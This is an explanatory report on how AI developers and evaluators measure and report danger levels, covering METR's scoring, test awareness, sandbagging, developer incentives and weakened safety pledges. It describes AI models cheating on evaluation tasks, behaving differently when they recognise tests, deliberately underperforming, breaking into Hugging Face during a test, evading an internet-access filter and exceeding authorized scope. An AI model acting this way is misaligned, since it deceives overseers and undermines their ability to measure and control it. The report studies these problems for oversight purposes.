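The scoring rule matters so much because few tasks are long enough to measure the time horizon of a model like Sol. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set take people eight hours or more, so a few runs can determine where Sol's fitted curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks without cheating. In 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 45, fails in 33 and cheats in 22. We can draw the kind of curve METR uses through the success rates at these two task lengths.

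| Treatment of the 22 cheating runs | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 45 of 100 | 11 hours |
| Discard | 45 of 78 | 36 hours |
| Count as successes | 67 of 100 | 290 hours |

When cheating counts as failure, the curve crosses 50% between the two task lengths that the model attempted. When it counts as success, the model is still above 50% on the longest tasks, so the crossing point has to be extrapolated. The curve falls so slowly that it doesn't reach 50% until 290 hours, although the example includes no tasks longer than 16 hours.

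METR did not consider any of its three values for Sol a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so the interval for the middle value extends to more than five years of full-time work.

The lowest value is the most plausible of the three, but it is too low if Sol could have solved some of the tasks without cheating, and too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so slightly different instructions might give the same model a different horizon.

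The best rule for scoring cheating also depends on the danger being measured. An agent that fakes its results does not speed up AI research, so counting cheating as failure makes sense when judging self-improvement. For hacking, finding and exploiting a bug in the test environment is evidence of a relevant skill, but METR's usual rule counts it as evidence of inability.

METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the model below even the High threshold. These conclusions are probably right, but the trend is weak evidence when a test is meant to detect a model that departs from it.

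Cheating also makes models harder to compare, because some cheat much more than others and would gain the most if testers counted cheating as success. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that models from those two companies took the seven best places in Gray Swan's test of reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating in that test suggests that capable models need not cheat often, but it might still cheat on METR's tasks, which are different.

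A low rate of bad behaviour is not entirely reassuring either. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

### How often models recognize a test

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask a model whether a conversation comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best drew out its ability to tell the two apart.

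The reported score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination would give 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

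Small score differences between models mean little, because the method also affects the scores. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than the gap between the best OpenAI model and Claude Opus 4.6. All the judges also found real-use transcripts from Claude models more like real use than those from other models, so a collection with many Claude transcripts would make tests look easier to recognize.

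Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise. Other researchers count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found such mentions in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests of scheming. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. In one OpenAI training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

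The rates show that awareness can increase severalfold within a single training run. The finished model may therefore recognize a test that seemed realistic to it earlier in training. Because the rates come from different tests, they do not show that Anthropic's models are more aware than OpenAI's.

A model's written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it notices tests on its own, because it can recognize a test without mentioning it. Models that don't reason at length before answering mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't clearly behave as though they were unaware of them. The true rate is therefore somewhere between how often a model mentions tests unprompted and how often it can identify them when asked, and these can be very far apart.

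Anthropic also acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its tools for measuring this awareness are imperfect (reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

### What awareness does to behaviour

The best recent comparison found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use, whereas the usual fear is that they behave well only when they think someone is testing them. In this November 2026 study, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings they came across during a task, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymized records of people using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six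 models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Their success seemed to depend most on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in their materials. In the latter case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

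A score could therefore change even if a model became no more careful. Suppose a model guesses the purpose correctly in 60% of runs and makes the opposite guess in the rest. At the rates above, it would succeed about 46% of the time. If its successor guessed correctly in 80% of runs, it would succeed about 54% of the time. A public tracker would show an eight-point improvement in safety that came entirely from better guessing.

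The researchers could match test cases with real ones only roughly, and they studied only six models, all from one company. Respecting a warning during a programming task is also very different from refusing to take part in a catastrophe. But the result is good evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't always make models look safer.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which draws on the study, adds that models with better test scores still tended to respect warnings more in real use. A test like this can therefore be useful for comparing models even when its absolute rates are badly wrong. But any indicator that turns a test result into a probability of harm depends on those rates, so errors in them make it less reliable.

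Researchers can also test for a causal effect by identifying patterns of activity inside the model associated with recognizing a test, then strengthening or suppressing them. Li and colleagues cite several experiments, including some by Anthropic, in which doing so changed behaviour relevant to safety. This method helps evaluators estimate how much of a good result depends on the model recognizing the test, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for closed models.

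### Sandbagging on request and sandbagging by choice

It is easy to make a model sandbag on purpose. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that frontier models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). A normal score on general tests therefore does not prove that a low score on a danger test reflects the model's real ability. A developer could also arrange for a low score in this way, although that would be deception by the company, not the model.

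There is much less evidence that models deliberately underperform without being instructed to. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites 2024 work by Meinke and colleagues in which some frontier models strategically underperformed as part of spontaneous scheming. This shows that it can happen, but not how often it happens in the tests developers use to assign danger levels. Anthropic's risk report raises the possibility that a misaligned model might hide an ability so that it is more likely to be deployed or is monitored less closely.

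The lack of documented cases is only moderately reassuring, because successful sandbagging looks the same as inability. Psychologists have a similar problem with people who fake memory loss, and one way to detect them is to look for scores lower than guessing would produce. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses every answer should get about 25 right. A score of 10 or lower would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests, so it suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

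This check does not seem to work on small language models. When researchers told Llama-3-8B to underperform, it mostly favoured a particular answer position. If the correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always chooses the same position gets about 25% right, the same as a model that knows nothing. Shuffling the options can reveal this pattern, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* warns that a more sophisticated model could imitate the answers of a weaker one.

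Evaluators can also try to recover the hidden ability. Tice and colleagues did this by adding random noise inside models, which can disrupt deliberate underperformance more than it damages the underlying skill. To test such methods, researchers need models whose true ability they know. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some to underperform on tests and others as decoys, and a second team tried to identify the underperformers. According to the paper, current models are unlikely to escape even basic monitoring for sandbagging, but this is less certain for future models. Models trained to underperform may also be easier or harder to catch than models that do so on their own.

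How much a model must sandbag to avoid a warning depends on how close its true score is to the cut-off. On OpenAI's test of virology troubleshooting, GPT-6 Astra would have had to spoil about 44% of its correct answers to fall below the cut-off. But on the Critical test involving virus shells, where Astra fell just short, a model that could reach the cut-off would need to lose only 12% of its score to score the same as Astra. Nothing suggests that Astra did this, but evaluators should look hardest for sandbagging when a model falls just short of a danger level.

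### Are these effects artefacts of artificial tests?

One response is that such distortions are better evidence about the tests than about the models. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are so contrived that its results are almost useless for judging whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or threaten humanity. On this view, a model that cheats on a badly designed puzzle has found a flaw in the puzzle. Similarly, a model may misbehave in a simulation because it correctly infers that nobody will get hurt.

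Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's models respected warnings more often in real use than in the test. METR itself gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment when it assessed leading companies in early 2026, and it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

But the same assessment found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. METR's evidence included incidents from inside the companies as well as its own tests. Models also sometimes mistake real use for a test, as in up to 23.5% of the Codex cases. If a model takes fewer precautions because it thinks nothing is real, some of its mistakes will cause real harm. Artificial tasks can also cause real harm. In an extreme example, agents broke into Hugging Face in an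 attempt to do well on a cybersecurity test.

The argument that these results are artefacts of the test is therefore strongest against dramatic conclusions drawn from a single staged scenario. It does not make the indicators trustworthy, because a score from an artificial test is distorted whether the model or the test is at fault.

Developers try to address this by making tests more realistic. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI takes anonymized conversations from real use and has different models continue them from the same point. When the task requires tools, another model simulates the tools' responses. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the situation is artificial. More capable models are more likely to notice them, so the tests have to become more realistic with each generation of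 models.

Evaluators also cannot easily tell whether making tests more realistic has worked. If a model then mentions tests less often, it may be detecting fewer of them or just mentioning fewer of those it detects. OpenAI therefore compares test results with behaviour in training, internal work and public use, and gives automated auditors large amounts of computing power to search for failures its fixed tests miss.

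Observing a model in real use is the best way to check tests of common behaviour, such as respecting warnings. It is much less useful for catastrophic risks, because the most important failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary use, and developers need to find them before release.

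## What do developers gain from reporting a low or a high level?

Developers do most of the testing before release, so they have the first chance to shape what the public hears about a model. They can benefit from understating or overstating the danger. Reporting a low level helps them avoid delays, security costs and nervous customers, while reporting a high level advertises the product as powerful.

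### Reasons to report a low level

At OpenAI, a higher danger level means stricter security, more expensive monitoring and possibly a halt to development. A developer that rates the same model one level lower can avoid much of this.

A reputation for danger can also lead the government to restrict a model. The Future of Life Institute reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days on national security grounds. Fable 5 was a safeguarded successor to Mythos, the model that had found thousands of software flaws. OpenAI's Sol later faced similar restrictions. The order did not depend on a danger level set by the company, but publicizing a model's hacking ability probably makes such an order more likely.

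Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to make their models safe, but also to make them merely look safe, which is cheaper. Investors have similar concerns. The analyst Trevor Noren says in the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that the more immediate question is what misbehaving models mean for a company's ability to grow.

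Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays a stronger version of this argument, in which the investors and computing providers behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company that starts out caring about safety would have to act like any other business. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the precedent of Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Boeing needed a regulator's approval to sell the plane, whereas AI developers assign their own danger levels.

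### Reasons to report a high level

According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, OpenAI announced in 2019 that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, and released it in stages over the rest of the year. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and the announcement probably brought it much more attention than an ordinary release would have.

A high level doesn't seem to deter customers. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), citing a source who spoke to Reuters, reports that OpenAI told investors its growth had accelerated after it launched Astra, the first model it rated Critical. Annualized revenue had reached $50 billion, and the company expected $70 billion by the end of the year. Customers presumably bought Astra because it was good at their work. But a model that can find flaws in a browser is also likely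 to be good at fixing software, so a Critical level in cybersecurity advertises the model's usefulness, whether or not OpenAI intends it to.

A high level can also justify selling the strongest version of a model only to selected customers. Restricting sales this way is a sensible precaution if the model is dangerous, but it also saves scarce computing power, makes the model harder for rivals to copy and gives the chosen customers a reason to pay more.

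Finally, warnings can lead to rules that burden competitors. According to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, Vice President Vance found it odd that AI companies were begging for regulation and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse". The article also raises the possibility that rules designed for the biggest companies could make life harder for smaller ones. They could, but California's SB 53 is weak evidence of this, because its heaviest duties apply only to large developers.

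A developer can pursue both kinds of reward at once by announcing that its model is extremely capable and that its safeguards are sufficient. The first claim attracts investors, and the second reassures customers and regulators. OpenAI made both claims about Astra in September. They may well have been true, but a company with no interest in safety would also want people to believe them. The second claim deserves more scepticism, because OpenAI published strong evidence of Astra's hacking ability but had written no standard in advance for judging whether its safeguards were good enough.

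### What outsiders can infer

A high reported level of risk would be very convincing if developers were known to want only to look safe, because they would have no selfish reason to report it. Since they also have a motive to exaggerate the risk, a high level is less convincing.

Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous and that half of developers report honestly. The other half always report whatever suits them.

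| What the other developers do | Chance of danger after a high report | Chance of danger after a low report |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly too | 100% | 0% |
| Always report low | 100% | 11% |
| Always report high | 33% | 0% |
| Half always low, half always high | 43% | 8% |

When some dishonest developers overstate the level and others understate it, neither a high nor a low report is completely reliable, whereas one of them would be if they all misreported in the same direction. The reports are still informative, since a model with a high report is more than five times as likely to be dangerous as one with a low report. But a reader who sees only one report can't tell which kind of developer it came from.

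People seem to discount both low and high reports. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, observes that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Someone who dismisses every warning as marketing and every reassurance as self-interest will learn nothing, even from honest developers.

### How to shade a result without lying

A developer can raise or lower the danger level it reports without making a false statement, because it chooses which tests to run, how hard to try to elicit the model's abilities, which version to test, where to set the cut-off, when to test and what to publish. There are documented disputes about most of these choices, but none of the examples below proves that a company meant to mislead anyone.

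The simplest way for a developer to avoid a bad result is not to run the test. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's dangerous-capability evaluations had "gaping holes", including no data on automated AI research. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the company did not respond to the institute's survey. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI stopped assigning danger levels to persuasion and said it would manage persuasion through its usage rules and product design. That division of work is defensible, but it means that no future OpenAI model can reach a danger level for persuasion, however persuasive it becomes.

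Elicitation can raise or lower a score. Given a choice like the one between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a developer would prefer the higher score for advertising and the lower one for staying below a threshold. There seems to be no documented case of a company deliberately holding back its elicitation to get a lower danger level, but this would be hard to document because it would look much like running out of time.

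The choice of which model version to test matters because developers keep changing a model until they release it. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) credits Anthropic with the cautious approach of testing "safety-off" versions, on the assumption that an attacker could remove the refusals. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI often ran safety tests on near-final versions instead of the released ones. OpenAI replied that the two were basically identical. That month, Meta advertised a high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on a popular leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one that the public could download. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement and said that it experimented with many custom versions. The leaderboard's operators thought Meta should have made this much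 clearer.

Cut-offs can become vaguer as well as higher. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an unsigned secondary account, reports that version 2 of Anthropic's policy replaced numerical benchmarks with descriptions of ability. The risk-management organization SaferAI lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9, mainly for this reason. Anthropic had presented the new version in October 2024 as more flexible and nuanced. The change had some justification, since a fixed score can become meaningless once the questions appear in models' training data. But outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold described in words, as they can check whether it scored 50%.

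In the same *Financial Times* report, people who had tested OpenAI's models said they now had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient, automated tests. A short test can be enough for a clearly harmless model, but it makes a low level more likely for a model near a threshold, because testers have less time to find the prompt or tool that reveals a dangerous ability.

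Finally, developers can choose when to publish their results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. It said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. If that was true, the delay did not make the model more dangerous, but people were using it before they could see the test results.

### Volkswagen and the tuned product

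Volkswagen is the best-known case of a company tuning its product to a test. Two of its diesel models had passed the official laboratory test, but when researchers at West Virginia University drove them on ordinary roads in 2013, one emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. In September 2015, after US regulators threatened not to approve its next models, it admitted that the cars contained software that detected the laboratory test and fully ran the pollution controls only during it. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

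An AI model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would have much the same effect as Volkswagen's software. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but an AI developer could produce this behaviour by accident, by rewarding good results in training on scenarios that look like tests. Investigators might then find a misleading score but no dishonest employee or incriminating email.

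The choices above are closer to the legal tricks that carmakers used in fuel tests than to Volkswagen's illegal software. Manufacturers could tape over gaps in the bodywork and fit specially prepared tyres, which reduced fuel use in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the West Virginia study, found that new European cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in official tests in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. The official figures became much less accurate even though most of the industry obeyed the rules. An index of AI risk could drift in the same way if every developer made slightly more favourable choices each year.

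A car's emissions are easier to check than an AI model's risk. Researchers could attach a device to the exhaust pipe on the road and measure the same gas in the same units as the laboratory, but nobody can safely run a real-world test of whether a model helps a terrorist.

### Promises that changed

A developer can also keep a danger level unchanged but weaken what happens when a model reaches it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to stop development if a model breached them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. Anthropic's policy had already promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

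Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. It now commits to pausing only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

The argument is reasonable, because a lone pause would gain little time if rivals were a few months behind, and it would reduce Anthropic's influence over how the industry develops. But the exception could easily leave the rule with no effect. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as neck-and-neck. If two leading developers are roughly level and each will stop only when it is well ahead, neither will stop, however dangerous their models become.

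Tech Trenches compares these changes with Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic had the promise when it was worth $4 billion, still had it in September 2025 when it was worth $183 billion, and removed it when it was worth $380 billion. The blogger rightly does not claim that one caused the other, since Anthropic's value rose so steadily that almost any policy change would have come at a record high. The dates are better evidence that breaking the promise did Anthropic little financial harm, because its next private funding round valued it at $965 billion.

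Other developers have added exceptions too. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that some frameworks let a developer lower its protections if a competitor has released a model with similar abilities and weaker protections. OpenAI's 2025 framework has such a clause, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

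These clauses assume that if criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, a second source adds little harm. This is less convincing if the two models have different strengths, or if the first developer might still fix its mistake. The clauses can also reinforce each other, because if one developer weakens its safeguards in response to a careless rival, a third can cite both. Readers also can no longer look up which protections a "Critical" level guarantees, because that depends partly on what other companies have done.

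The same problem affects the industry's support for a general pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed the option of slowing down, but the Future of Life Institute points out that each would act only if many companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under verifiable terms. The proposals also do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so a company could sincerely promise to pause and never have to do it.

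### Did nine of twelve companies move their thresholds?

A picture caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* makes the broadest claim about changed commitments, that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew. The caption cites no source, and the claim looks doubtful.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, including leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and smaller ones such as Cohere and Magic. An earlier edition, METR (2025), also uses the number nine, but for the companies that had published policies since METR's first comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Somebody may have confused these later companies with companies that changed their minds, but this is a guess.

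The best-supported count of companies that have weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally is four. The Future of Life Institute names them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and its reviewers use the phrase "moving goalpost". The true number could be higher, because the institute graded only five of METR's twelve companies. But for the count to reach nine, at least five of the eight companies it didn't name must have retreated too.

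The caption also doesn't distinguish between raising a threshold, which lets more capable models pass without a warning, and dropping a promise to pause, after which a company may still issue the warning but carry on. The four documented cases are mainly of the second kind, so they are better evidence that developers will carry on despite a warning than that they have raised their thresholds.

### Are the warnings marketing?

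A developer that issues a warning only to attract attention should be unwilling to pay much to be believed. Suppose any developer gains $2 billion from being believed, and one that thinks its model is dangerous also expects to avoid $3 billion in damage by pausing its release. Both kinds of developer would accept a pause that cost $1 billion, so it wouldn't distinguish them. Only the sincere developer would accept a pause that cost $4 billion, and neither would accept one that cost $6 billion. A useful signal therefore has to be expensive enough to deter a developer that doesn't believe its own warning.

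OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 were probably not very expensive. The company stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest run until the end of the month. It has not published the cost, but its revenue forecast allows a rough estimate. If annualized revenue was to rise from $50 billion to $70 billion over about three months, it would grow by about $1.5 billion a week. Falling two weeks behind that forecast would then cost about $3 billion in revenue over the following year, or 4% of the projected total. The real figure was probably much lower, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models and could use the idle computing power for other work.

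OpenAI also had reasons to pause that had nothing to do with what it believed about Astra. Its agents had just broken into Hugging Face, and a company that seemed unconcerned would have invited lawsuits and legislation, so even a cynical developer might well have paused. The pause that OpenAI announced in late September is stronger evidence that it was concerned. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. It set no end date, so it could not know how much it would lose by pausing.

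Anthropic's pauses are harder to interpret. TechRadar reports that Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Suspending evaluations prevents testing accidents but leaves the company with less evidence about its models' abilities. Pausing the training environments was probably a bigger sacrifice, which makes it more convincing.

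TechRadar also complained in September that none of the companies calling for a slowdown had named a model it would delay. OpenAI provided an example within weeks when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up some sales and prestige, but GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by 1 December, so customers waited at most about two months for an upgrade.

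OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is good evidence that it believed its own test results. Holding back a model that worked properly would have lost sales for no benefit, whereas releasing one that went beyond its instructions might have damaged customers' systems. But a company that cared only about money would also hold back a faulty product, so the decision is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would withhold a model that was popular with customers and dangerous only to other people.

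*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also put off its stock market listing until after 2026 while it continued its safety work. Waiting let Anthropic list first and raise more than $107 billion, including private placements. But The Paypers reports that OpenAI was seeking private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and expected to be ready to list in 2027. The delay therefore cost OpenAI much less than it seemed to, and a company might postpone a listing for many reasons other than safety.

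### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

In its share prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This warning appears to go against the company's financial interest, because it could deter people from buying the shares.

However, there is no visible sign that the warning reduced Anthropic's share price, although some investors may have offered less because of it. Newspapers had reported the same warning on 30 September, after a draft circulated among investors. In early October, prospective buyers still valued the company at up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates after a briefing on its finances and again when technology shares fell. In November, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of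 $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day.

The law also gives companies a good reason to list every risk they can think of, since shareholders can sue over a danger that a prospectus left out. Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Anthropic's was still unusually long, at 93 of 335 pages (28%). SpaceX, which also develops AI, used 38 of more than 250 pages (at most 15%), according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

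In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Mowshowitz, who worries about AI himself, also notes that the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If the warnings were advertising, Anthropic should have emphasized them, so legal caution explains this pattern better than marketing does. But this also means that readers can't tell from the prospectus whether a developer fears its models or its shareholders.

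Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test of whether it will give up money for a principle. The company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the government later designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. A company that only wanted to appear principled could have done so with less risk to its business. But the refusal concerned what customers may do with a model, and a company can hold firm on that while still choosing tests that make it look good.

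The most informative warning in the prospectus, though less dramatic than extinction, is that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well the models follow human intentions "may decline as a result". The first part is a claim about the present, and Anthropic could face legal action if it were false. The admission is also awkward for Anthropic, because its reassurances about future models will depend on those same measurements.

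## Can outside evaluators check what developers report?

Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims if the developer shows them its data, and in 2026 they found at least one claim they considered too reassuring. But the developer usually controls what evaluators may publish, so readers often have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. The most thorough check so far is METR's work inside Anthropic, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If research speeds up, developers and governments have less time to test each model and prepare for the next one.

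### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes METR's account at length, adds that they saw scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

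Evaluators rarely see this much, but METR still depended on Anthropic for nearly all its data. Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR's team, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. If the company's records were wrong, METR's results could easily be wrong too.

Anthropic has made at least one serious mistake about its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own August 2026 risk report and had not noticed it earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An evaluator who asked in early 2026 whether the filters were on would probably have received a sincere but wrong answer.

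### How METR estimated the speed-up

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

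Someone who could see only public models might have missed the change in the rate of progress. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the estimate uses three internal models that are better than any the public has seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them between July and October. thezvi points out that without these models, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

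When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make comparisons between companies less reliable. Gregory Lewis's objection to benchmark scales also applies here. If points near the top of a scale are easier to gain, scores could rise twice as fast without ability doing so.

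METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so it is much harder for outsiders to check than the 1.9 figure.

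Staff gave far higher figures for their own work. In informal polls and interviews, people using Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double their estimate from a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5.

A twelvefold gain in staff productivity might only double the pace of progress. This would happen if staff work took up 55% of the time needed to improve a model and waiting for experiments to run took up the rest.

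But the twelvefold figure may just be too high. An earlier Anthropic survey suggested that Mythos made employees four times as productive, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the survey question and how long people had spent answering it. People who have just finished a task quickly may forget the time they spent correcting the AI's mistakes, or count work they would never have done without AI.

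Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate productivity without relying on self-reports. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa put this figure into several standard economic models, which all implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful because AI can easily write ten lines where a person would write five. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, researchers could produce twice as much without AI models improving twice as fast.

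METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, or because the index has sometimes understated how much more useful models had become in practice. It could be too high because the index favours work that is easy to check, which AI agents do best. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, so an eleven-week study could still have missed something important.

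### What Anthropic said about itself

Anthropic had published several figures of its own by then. They cover different dates and measure different things from METR's, but the two are easy to confuse because several of Anthropic's figures also involve the number two.

| Reading | Date or models covered | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report | Models up to 15 July | Speed of research compared with having no AI help | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
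| Anthropic's automation index | August | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | 26% |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of progress | No |
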